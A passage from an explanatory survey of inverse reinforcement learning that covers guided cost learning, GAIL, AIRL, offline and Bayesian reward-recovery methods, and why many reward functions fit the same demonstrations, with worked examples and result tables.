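Finn and colleagues then tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand (the appendix gives 20 for the first task). The first task was to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. With a cost function that the researchers had designed by hand, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot had to locate a cup from camera images and pour almonds into it from another cup.

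The comparison method was relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the same kind of neural network. Placing a plate counted as a success if the plate went into the right slot without breaking. The pouring score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy method | Policy trained alongside the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
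|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The affine cost replaces the network's learned features with the robot's raw measurements, so it can express only quadratic costs. Its failure shows that the pouring task needed a more flexible cost. The relative entropy method used the flexible network but a fixed sampler, and it used more samples than guided cost learning did. In the simulations, more samples generally didn't help such methods, because every sample came from the same distribution.

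The gap between 84.7% and 34% suggests that the finished cost does not describe the pouring task correctly, because a new policy trained on a correct cost should do about as well as the one trained alongside it. Finn and colleagues conclude that the costs for their complex robot tasks explain the demonstrations only locally. Training compares the demonstrations with the current policy's trajectories, so it corrects the cost near those trajectories and leaves it nearly arbitrary elsewhere. The policy trained alongside the cost reached good behaviour by following a series of earlier versions of it. A new policy starts with different behaviour, where the finished cost may steer it the wrong way.

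They suggest a second cause. Training with the cup in a new position gives the algorithm examples of failure there, which an already trained cost function lacks. Either way, they say one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. That is fine for someone who wants almonds poured, but it gives up on learning what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

### The link to generative adversarial networks

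The *generative adversarial network*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, also trains two models in turn. A generator produces artificial examples, such as images of faces, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. Each update of the generator makes its output harder to tell from real data. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved that guided cost learning is a special case of this method.

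If real trajectories have probability $p(\tau)$ and generated ones $q(\tau)$, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, its best possible output is $p/(p+q)$. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this ratio from scratch. But a policy's action probabilities are known, so the discriminator can take $q$ as given and learn only $p$. Using the maximum-entropy model for $p$ gives

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{R(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{R(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

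Finn and colleagues show that the value of $Z$ that makes this classifier most accurate is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning. At that value, the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the network weights equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective. The generator's loss equals the learned cost minus the entropy of the policy, the same quantity that the sampler minimises in guided cost learning.

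Because $q$ is known, the optimal reward also stays the same throughout training. The log-odds of $D$ are $R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$, and when the policy changes, the last term changes with it. An ordinary discriminator has to change every time the generator does. Finn and colleagues therefore expected this form of discriminator to make training more stable.

Finn and colleagues give a reason to use a discriminator even though the policy's known probabilities would allow behavioural cloning, which simply maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Suppose some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the policy can only produce a single bell curve of steering angles. Maximum likelihood spreads the curve over both groups, which centres it on the obstacle. Adversarial training tends to settle on one side instead, which loses variety but makes each trajectory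 look like something a driver would do.

Economists use a related technique, the method of simulated moments, which adjusts a model until averages in simulated data match those in real data. Rawat and Rust describe a 2023 result showing that, with enough data, adversarial estimation with a simple logistic discriminator is equivalent to this method with the averages weighted optimally.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

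Guided cost learning produces both a cost and a policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why someone who only wants the policy should learn a cost. They showed that running inverse reinforcement learning and then training a policy on the learned cost yields the policy whose visitation counts for state-action pairs are closest to the demonstrator's, with an entropy bonus. The penalty that inverse reinforcement learning places on complicated costs determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the counts match exactly.

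In this view, costs are only the Lagrange multipliers that make the policy's behaviour match the demonstrations, much like the feature weights in the original maximum-entropy derivation, so a method can optimise that match directly.

An exact match would be a poor goal with a small set of recordings, because the policy could never enter a state that the recordings happen to lack. Ho and Ermon therefore minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Up to a constant, it equals the best score that a discriminator can achieve:

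$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big].$$

Here $D$ is close to 1 for demonstrated behaviour, although Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the discriminator and a policy step that uses $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as its reward. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

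Ho and Ermon tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true cost. On the more complex tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Errors compound in behavioural cloning because a small mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next mistake is more likely. However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task.

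The method imitates successfully but does not recover a reward function. The best discriminator outputs the demonstrator's count for a state-action pair divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the policy's counts. Without an entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used in only one task, training ideally ends with the policy matching the demonstrator exactly, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every action then receives the same reward, $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$, whether it pours almonds into the cup or onto the floor.

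Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Before training ends, the discriminator's output depends on the current policy's mistakes, because it shows which states that policy visits too rarely or too often. Rawat and Rust add that visitation counts depend on the dynamics, so a reward built from them also depends on the training environment. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully classify the method as inverse reinforcement learning, because the method doesn't recover the reward.

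### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues does keep a reward, but it judges whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it into practice and found that it learned very poorly. Their own method, usually abbreviated AIRL, uses the same structure for single steps:

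$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The network learns $f$, and the current policy supplies $\pi(a \mid s)$. Each round collects trajectories from the policy, trains the discriminator to separate them from the demonstrations, and then improves the policy with any reinforcement learning method. The policy's reward is

$$\log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

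The denominators cancel, which leaves the simple expression on the right. Summed over a trajectory and averaged, it is the total of $f$ plus the entropy bonus, so the policy solves the soft forward problem with $f$ as the reward. (The background section of the paper prints the left-hand side with the opposite sign, but the algorithm and the appendix have it this way round.)

Suppose the demonstrator turns left at a junction with probability 0.75 and the policy does so with probability 0.5. If both reach the junction equally often, the best discriminator outputs $0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6$ for a left turn, so the policy's reward for turning left is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. For a right turn, the output is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.333$ and the reward is $-0.693$. The policy therefore turns left more often in the next round.

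| Policy's probability of turning left | Discriminator output | Policy's reward for turning left | $f$ for turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.405 | −0.288 |
| 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.223 | −0.288 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.288 |

The discriminator's output still ends at 0.5, and the policy's reward ends at zero. But $f$ stays at $\log 0.75 = -0.288$ throughout, because only the known policy probability changes. An output of 0.5 requires $e^{f(s,a)} = \pi(a \mid s)$, and by the end the policy equals the demonstrator's. So $f$ is the log of the demonstrator's action probability, which under soft optimality with $\lambda = 1$ is the soft advantage.

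According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this result requires the policy to have converged to the demonstrator's wherever the data reach, and the discriminator to be flexible enough to represent the best possible classifier. If the demonstrator reaches a junction more often than the policy does, the best $f$ also includes the log of the ratio of their visit frequencies, so $f$ settles only once those frequencies match.

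Even when those conditions hold, the soft advantage isn't the demonstrator's original reward, because it also reflects expected later gains on the existing roads. Using it as a reward reproduces the same behaviour in the same environment, but if a bridge closes, it still favours the turns that used to lead there. Its values are log-probabilities, which behavioural cloning can estimate without training a reward network and a policy in turn. According to the lecture note, the main task is therefore to split the advantage into a reward and the change in later value. Fu and colleagues attempt this with a version whose reward depends only on the state.

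Fu and colleagues compared how well the methods imitated demonstrations in the training environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, and the scores are true rewards averaged over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
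| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and generative adversarial imitation learning perform about equally well, and both come close to the demonstrator's performance. This contradicts the belief that learning a reward makes imitation less efficient. The whole-trajectory method does reasonably well only on the pendulum, and on Swimmer it barely beats random actions, which score −11.5. The state-only restriction lowers the score only slightly on three tasks but by about half on Half-Cheetah.

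Fu and colleagues remark that such scores amount in a sense to testing on the training set. The scores also measure only the policy, which can be good even when the reward trained alongside it is not, as the almond example showed.

### Why the alternation often fails

Whole trajectories cause trouble because their weights depend on the product of many probabilities. If a sampler's action probabilities are 5% too low at each of 100 steps, the trajectory's weight is about 170 times too large. A few samples then dominate the estimate. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes AIRL's move to single steps to this variance. Fu and colleagues also found that a discriminator for whole trajectories overfits easily, since it has few training examples, each with many details it could memorise.

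Single-step discriminators can overfit too. In *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020) studied games that generate a new level for every round. A discriminator can separate demonstrations from the policy's attempts by recognising the levels, for instance by counting the objects in them, and ignore how the game was played. With 40 demonstrations in a maze of connected rooms, the discriminator's error quickly fell to zero and the reward was useless. Ordinary AIRL needed 1,000 demonstrations to do well. When Sestini and colleagues trained the policy on the same 40 levels as the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use the levels to separate demonstrations from attempts. The 40 demonstrations then produced a reward that also worked on new levels.

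A discriminator can also be too weak. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the adversarial method to the reasoning of language models, warns that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the reward noisy and open to exploitation. Its remedy is to use several discriminator updates per policy update, keep a store of old examples, and cap the size of rewards. Sestini and colleagues instead used three to five policy updates per discriminator update, because their discriminator was learning too fast. No single ratio suits every task, so researchers have to find the right one by trial and error.

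The policy is also hard to train, because reinforcement learning methods assume a fixed reward and here the reward changes with every discriminator update. Many of these methods also keep a running estimate of future rewards, which goes out of date when the reward scale shifts. Sestini and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards to a constant average and spread, together with using older samples, made training steadier on most of their tasks.

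The arbitrary level of the reward also matters when episodes can vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best policy if all episodes have the same length. But if the policy can end an episode and most learned rewards are negative, the best plan is to end it as soon as possible, for example by having the character die. Sestini and colleagues prevent this by extending every episode to a fixed length. The choice of reward formula can also affect episode length, because $-\log(1 - D)$ is always positive and favours long episodes, while $\log D$, which some versions use, is always negative and favours short ones.

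Finally, the reward network can lose what it learned earlier in training. Once the policy stops making a certain mistake, the discriminator no longer receives examples of it, and later updates can erase the low reward that discouraged it. A new policy trained on the final reward may then make the mistake again. The almond experiment showed the same weakness. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by including samples from the previous 20 rounds when they train the discriminator. Sestini and colleagues do the same, and also use a reward from an earlier stage of training instead of the final one.

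With so many adjustments, comparisons between methods partly measure how well each was tuned. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared over 50 design choices by training more than 500,000 agents. Its results suggest that demonstrations from trained policies are a poor substitute for human ones, so an algorithm tested only on artificial data may do badly with people. The benchmarks of Ho and Ermon and of Fu and colleagues all used artificial demonstrators. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compared a range of automatically tuned algorithms in the same set-up. Its main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

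### Attempts to stabilise it in 2025 and 2026

One line of work limits how fast the reward can change. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, still update a reward and a policy in turns, but they choose each reward update so that the likelihood of the demonstrations should not fall. Calculating the true likelihood of a new reward would require a new optimal policy. They instead calculate an approximation $\ell_{\text{old}}$ that keeps the old policy, and prove that

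$$\ell(\text{new reward}) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\text{new reward}) - C\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. An update that raises the right-hand side above the current likelihood is therefore safe.

With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula makes $C$ about 1.1 billion, which is a problem because it permits only tiny changes. The proof also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal after every update. The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable number and trains the policy for only a few rounds at a time, so the guarantee applies only to the idealised version.

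PIRO still did well in experiments. The table gives the average true reward over five runs on four simulated walking and running tasks, with one demonstration per task.

| Task | Generative adversarial imitation learning | AIRL | PIRO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 997 | 991 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Walker2d | 4,158 | 73 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,536 | 14 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,299 | 2,251 | 12,587 | 12,266 |

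AIRL, which nearly matched its demonstrators in the tests by Fu and colleagues, failed almost completely on two of these tasks. It had one demonstration here instead of 50, and Chen and colleagues standardised the batch sizes and training lengths across methods, which may have suited some better than others. An earlier likelihood-based method came much closer to PIRO than either adversarial method did. On a harder task, turning a pen with a robotic hand, PIRO scored 254 against the demonstrator's 1,063, even with ten demonstrations. PIRO also took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL.

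Other methods add a second source of guidance. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2025) applied AIRL to a two-player form of poker, where the true reward arrives only at the end of each hand and depends heavily on luck. AIRL had trouble learning an informative reward there. The hybrid version also trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions directly, and it learns faster and more steadily. With copying, however, the policy soon makes so few bad moves that the discriminator has little to learn from, so the method adds random noise. Where the true rewards of the demonstrations are available, it can also pull the learned reward towards them. That may help to train a poker player, but records of real people's behaviour don't include true rewards. *FM-IRL* (2025) also adds a separate module to steady the policy.

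Another approach keeps the discriminator the same but changes the formula that converts its output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the usual formulas come from statistical theory that ignores stability. It instead proposes searching automatically for a formula, scoring each candidate by how closely the trained policy's trajectories resemble the demonstrations. This score does not measure whether the learned reward is correct.

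In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that penalises both large rewards and large departures from a reference policy. For fixed penalties, they prove that the performance gap between the learner and the demonstrator, with the penalties included, is at most proportional to $1/K + 1/N$, where $K$ is the number of practice episodes and $N$ the number of demonstrations. The result does not bound the error in the learned reward.

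Even with these changes, training still requires running the policy in the environment. Ho and Ermon's method needed about as many trials in the environment as it had taken to train the demonstrator on the true reward. AIRL needs new trajectories from the current policy at every discriminator update, even in early rounds when that policy is still bad. Bad trajectories in a simulator only waste computing time, but a health economist working from records of physicians' decisions cannot try out a half-trained policy on patients.

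## Can a reward be learned without alternating with a policy?

Several methods avoid repeatedly retraining a policy as the reward changes by learning the action values $Q$ first, then calculating the reward from them using the soft Bellman equation. This calculation takes one subtraction, whereas finding $Q$ for a given reward requires planning through the whole environment. Some of these methods work entirely from stored records, which suits problems such as learning from physicians' decisions.

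### One network for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the objective behind adversarial imitation. The reward maximises, and the policy minimises,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy along its trajectories and $\psi$ is a *regulariser*, a penalty on unwanted rewards such as very large ones. They then search over $Q$ instead of over $r$. With $\lambda = 1$, any choice of $Q$ determines a soft value $V$ and a *softmax* policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation then gives the reward:

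$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose the ring road has an action value of −10 and leads to a junction with a soft value of −7. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for taking it must be $-10 - 0.9 \times (-7) = -3.7$.

For any given $Q$, the policy that minimises the objective is the softmax above, so there is no second player left to train. The policy's total reward plus entropy bonus is also simply the soft value of the starting state. Substituting both facts leaves one function to maximise:

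$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[r(s,a)] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - \psi(r).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because the other averages are per step. Garg and colleagues prove that this function is concave in $Q$, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The proof applies to the values of $Q$, and training a neural network's weights can still stop short of the maximum.

IQ-Learn avoids alternation entirely only when the actions are discrete and few. When they are continuous, as a robot's joint torques are, the sum over actions in the soft value becomes an integral that usually cannot be computed exactly. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy network to approximate the softmax, which requires some alternation.

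In simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the walking humanoid, compared with 233 for generative adversarial imitation learning and 5,313 for the demonstrator. It scored within 8% of the demonstrator on the other four tasks. These runs used the simulator during training, but a second version needs only the recorded demonstrations.

### What the regulariser decides

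Kang shows that the first two terms of the IQ-Learn objective equal the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions. Without the regulariser, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning. Adding any number $c(s)$ to all the action values in a state changes these two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves their sum unchanged, so only the regulariser determines the level of $Q$ in each state.

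In the example with two routes, drivers choose route A 80% of the time, and the trip ends after the choice, so the reward equals $Q$. The data fix the gap between the rewards at 1.386. Among all pairs with that gap, a penalty on squared rewards, weighted by how often drivers take each route, is smallest at 0.277 for A and −1.109 for B. The penalty also shrinks the gap slightly. The method would return the same answer if drivers valued the routes at 10.693 and 9.307, which differ by the same amount. Kang calls this a preference of the penalty rather than statistical identification.

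On longer trips, the shift $c(s)$ changes the reward by $c(s)$ minus the discounted average of $c$ at the next state. That average depends on where each turn currently leads, so this reward, like AIRL's soft advantage, may fail after a bridge closes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and don't transfer easily. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on one task, a one-legged hopping robot. But adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the correlation, and the correlation doesn't measure how well the rewards work under new dynamics.

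### Merging the two loops

Another approach keeps an explicit reward network but avoids solving the forward problem for each update. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) looks for the reward whose softly optimal policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Each iteration of the algorithm makes one policy improvement, samples one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy, and updates the reward using the difference between them. The policy learns on a faster timescale than the reward, so it stays close to the best policy for the current reward.

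They prove that, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, the algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of a point where the likelihood stops improving. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such a point is the global maximum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the global result to very wide two-layer networks, but the bound on computation is proportional to $1/\epsilon^8$, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. Both results are about maximizing the likelihood, which is the same for all rewards that produce the same policy.

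These algorithms still need new trajectories. A later version by Zeng's group, which Kang describes, learns a model of the dynamics from stored data and trains the policy in that model, with a penalty for entering situations the data don't cover. This brings back the inner loop, and an accurate model is hard to learn when states have many dimensions. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) drops the explicit policy. It alternates between updating $Q$, assigning low values to actions missing from the records, and updating the reward to make the recorded actions more likely.

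### Estimating the policy first

Economists have long estimated the policy first and then the reward, following a 1993 method by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this approach under the name GenPQR, which starts with behavioural cloning.

That step already yields the soft advantage, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which explains the behaviour perfectly when used as a reward. Because probabilities sum to 1, the soft value under this reward is zero in every state, so it describes a person who sees no difference in value between future states. To get a different one, the researcher has to supply the average reward $g(s)$ in each state under some chosen weighting $\mu(a \mid s)$ of the actions. Often $\mu$ puts all the weight on a single *anchor action*, such as doing nothing, whose reward the researcher claims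 to know. The second step solves

$$Q^\mu(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\mu(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and sets $r(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,a') + g(s)$. The equation is linear, and repeated regressions on stored transitions can solve it without a simulator.

Suppose a physician sees an ill patient and treats them with probability 0.8. Waiting leaves the patient ill until the next visit, while treatment always cures the patient and ends the record, with no reward afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per visit, the inferred reward for treating depends heavily on the assumed reward for waiting.

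| Assumed reward for waiting | Inferred reward for treating | Predicted probability of treating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.87 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 5.87 | 0.8 |
| −2 | −4.13 | 0.8 |

The physician appears to value treatment highly in the first row and to dislike it in the last. Records of a million more patients would not help us choose between the rows. For some purposes the choice doesn't matter, because all rewards that explain the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. An economist comparing two treatment guidelines under those conditions could use $\log \pi$ directly as the reward.

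Errors in the first step carry over into the second, especially for rare actions. Estimating a probability of 0.001 as 0.002 shifts its logarithm by 0.69, as much as estimating 0.4 as 0.8. In simulations with 40 actions, GenPQR's mean squared reward error stayed below 0.5, while the error of an earlier method, which learned part of its solution only from the anchor action, rose above 4. Another test, with 20 actions, added a separate data set that recorded states and reward outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR using the anchor alone. The outcomes helped because they contain information about the reward that choices do not.

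*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) combines the two steps in a method called GLADIUS. It trains $Q$ to predict the recorded actions and, at the anchor action, to satisfy the soft Bellman equation with the known reward. Each record contains only one next state, so squaring the error in that equation would also penalise randomness in the environment. GLADIUS corrects for this with a second network that estimates the average next value. It therefore also alternates between training two networks, though neither is a policy.

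GLADIUS was tested on a standard economic problem in which a manager decides when to replace bus engines. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and replacement has a fixed cost. With 1,000 simulated histories, the average percentage error in the reward was 0.52% for GLADIUS, 72% for behavioural cloning and 113% for IQ-Learn. GLADIUS is given the reward of one action in advance, and IQ-Learn's objective does not use such information, so this accounts for part of the gap between them. The averages also mostly reflect low mileages, which make up most of the data. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in the histories, GLADIUS estimated a reward of −9.36, compared with a true reward of −10.

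### Recovering the reward from a diffusion policy

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, apply the sequential approach to continuous actions. Their method, LFIRL, begins with a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in small steps. Learning to remove noise amounts to learning in which direction an action should move to become more typical of the demonstrator. That direction is the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the action. Under soft optimality $\log \pi = (Q - V)/\lambda$, and $V$ does not depend on the action, so

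$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

LFIRL then trains each part once and freezes it before moving on.

1. A $Q$ network learns to match these gradients and to rate each demonstrated action above slightly altered versions of it. A second network estimates the soft value from $Q$.
2. A third network learns an offset $b(s)$ to add to $Q$ in each state, because the gradients leave that level undetermined.
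3. A reward network learns to output the corrected $Q$ minus the discounted next value.

In the second stage, Chen and colleagues choose offsets that keep both the offsets and the implied rewards small, and that set the value to zero in states where an episode has ended. As in IQ-Learn, a preference for small numbers determines the part of the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal. Performance fell on the tested tasks when they removed the offset.

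The tasks were navigating mazes of three sizes, operating kitchen objects with a robot arm (Franka Kitchen), pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), and turning a pen with a simulated hand (Adroit). The table gives training times, which include training the diffusion policy, and the correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over five runs.

| Task | LFIRL, hours | Fastest of eight other methods, hours | LFIRL, correlation | IQ-Learn, correlation |
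|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| PointMaze, medium | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| PointMaze, large | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Franka Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Adroit pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

LFIRL had the highest correlation on every task except Push-T, where a method that combines diffusion with adversarial training reached 0.83. LFIRL's performance declined with fewer demonstrations because its first stage learns only from actions close to the demonstrated ones. It also needs stored trajectories from a simple reference policy, such as one that acts at random. These are easy to collect in a maze, but hospital records contain no such trajectories.

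### A distribution over rewards

All the methods so far return a single reward. Bayesian methods instead return a probability distribution over rewards. They start with a *prior*, the distribution chosen before seeing any data, and use the demonstrations to update it to a *posterior*. Many earlier versions drew thousands of candidate rewards and solved the forward problem for each. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a distribution over action values.

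Their method, QVIRL, trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, along with a description of the state and action that determines how strongly different values vary together. These correlations matter because raising all the action values in a state by the same amount leaves the choices unchanged. The reward distribution then follows from

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

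QVIRL uses the maximum instead of the soft value because it assumes that people choose imperfectly now but judge each action as if they would choose perfectly afterwards. The maximum of several bell-shaped distributions isn't bell-shaped, so QVIRL takes the maximum over two actions at a time and approximates each result by a bell curve with the same mean and variance. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely while penalising reward distributions far from the prior.

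Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of cells, compared with 52.1% for the earlier variational method AVRIL and 88.8% for a much slower sampling method. The true rewards came from a bell-shaped distribution and the simulated demonstrators followed the choice rule that QVIRL assumes, so the test checks the approximations but not whether the intervals would be right for real people. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen images, using 20 demonstrations of each. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740.

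The distribution is reliable only where there is training data, and Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding trajectories from outside the demonstrations. More data of either kind can reduce uncertainty about how the demonstrator acts and where actions lead. But if two rewards predict the same choices everywhere, every demonstration is equally likely under both, so their relative probability in an exact posterior is the same as in the prior.

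## Why do many reward functions fit the same trajectories?

Many reward functions fit a softly optimal driver's policy, even when the policy is fully known. A perfectly optimal driver's behaviour narrows down the reward even less. Real records add to the ambiguity because they are short and leave out many roads.

### Constant rewards and units

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes of ambiguity for an optimal demonstrator. One cause is that a constant reward, like the zero reward mentioned earlier, fits any behaviour, and no set of experiments can rule it out. Someone with a constant reward is indifferent to everything and may happen to act like anyone else, so an algorithm that always recognised such people would get others wrong.

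Another cause is the choice of units. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. To remove this difference, they subtract the lowest reward and divide by the range, so over four states the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when their standardised versions match.

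The remaining cause matters more: behaviour in one environment can be optimal under rewards that differ in more than their units. Amin and Singh restate Ng and Russell's condition from 2000, which says that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a vector of state rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, so the condition means that no action leads to better states, on average, than the policy's own choice. The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form the *feasible reward set*, which is usually large. For example, if rewards may depend on actions, the set always includes a reward of 1 for whatever the driver was seen to do and 0 for anything else. Cao and colleagues use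 such rewards to show how little one can infer from strictly optimal behaviour.

Soft optimality removes some of this ambiguity. A constant reward no longer fits all behaviour, and the size of reward differences affects how often the driver chooses each route. If the gap between the ring road and the town route were 4 instead of 2, the driver would take the ring road 98% of the time instead of 88%. The researcher can infer the size of the gap from these frequencies only if they know the randomness parameter $\lambda$, because multiplying $\lambda$ and all rewards by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

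### Potential shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied a practical problem that turned out to matter for inverse reinforcement learning. Programmers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, such as a bonus for every step towards a destination. Without a matching penalty for steps away, the program can collect bonuses forever by moving back and forth. The paper traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of the wrong form and showed which form is safe.

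The safe form gives every state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a bridge has a potential of 10, while home and the office have a potential of 0. Driving from home onto the bridge adds 9 to the reward. Leaving the bridge for the office subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total change is zero. The total is also zero for every other route from home to the office, so the best route stays the best. But the two rewards describe the driver very differently, because the shaped reward implies that the driver loves getting onto the bridge and hates getting off it.

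This *potential shaping* preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling can make the resulting policy suboptimal.

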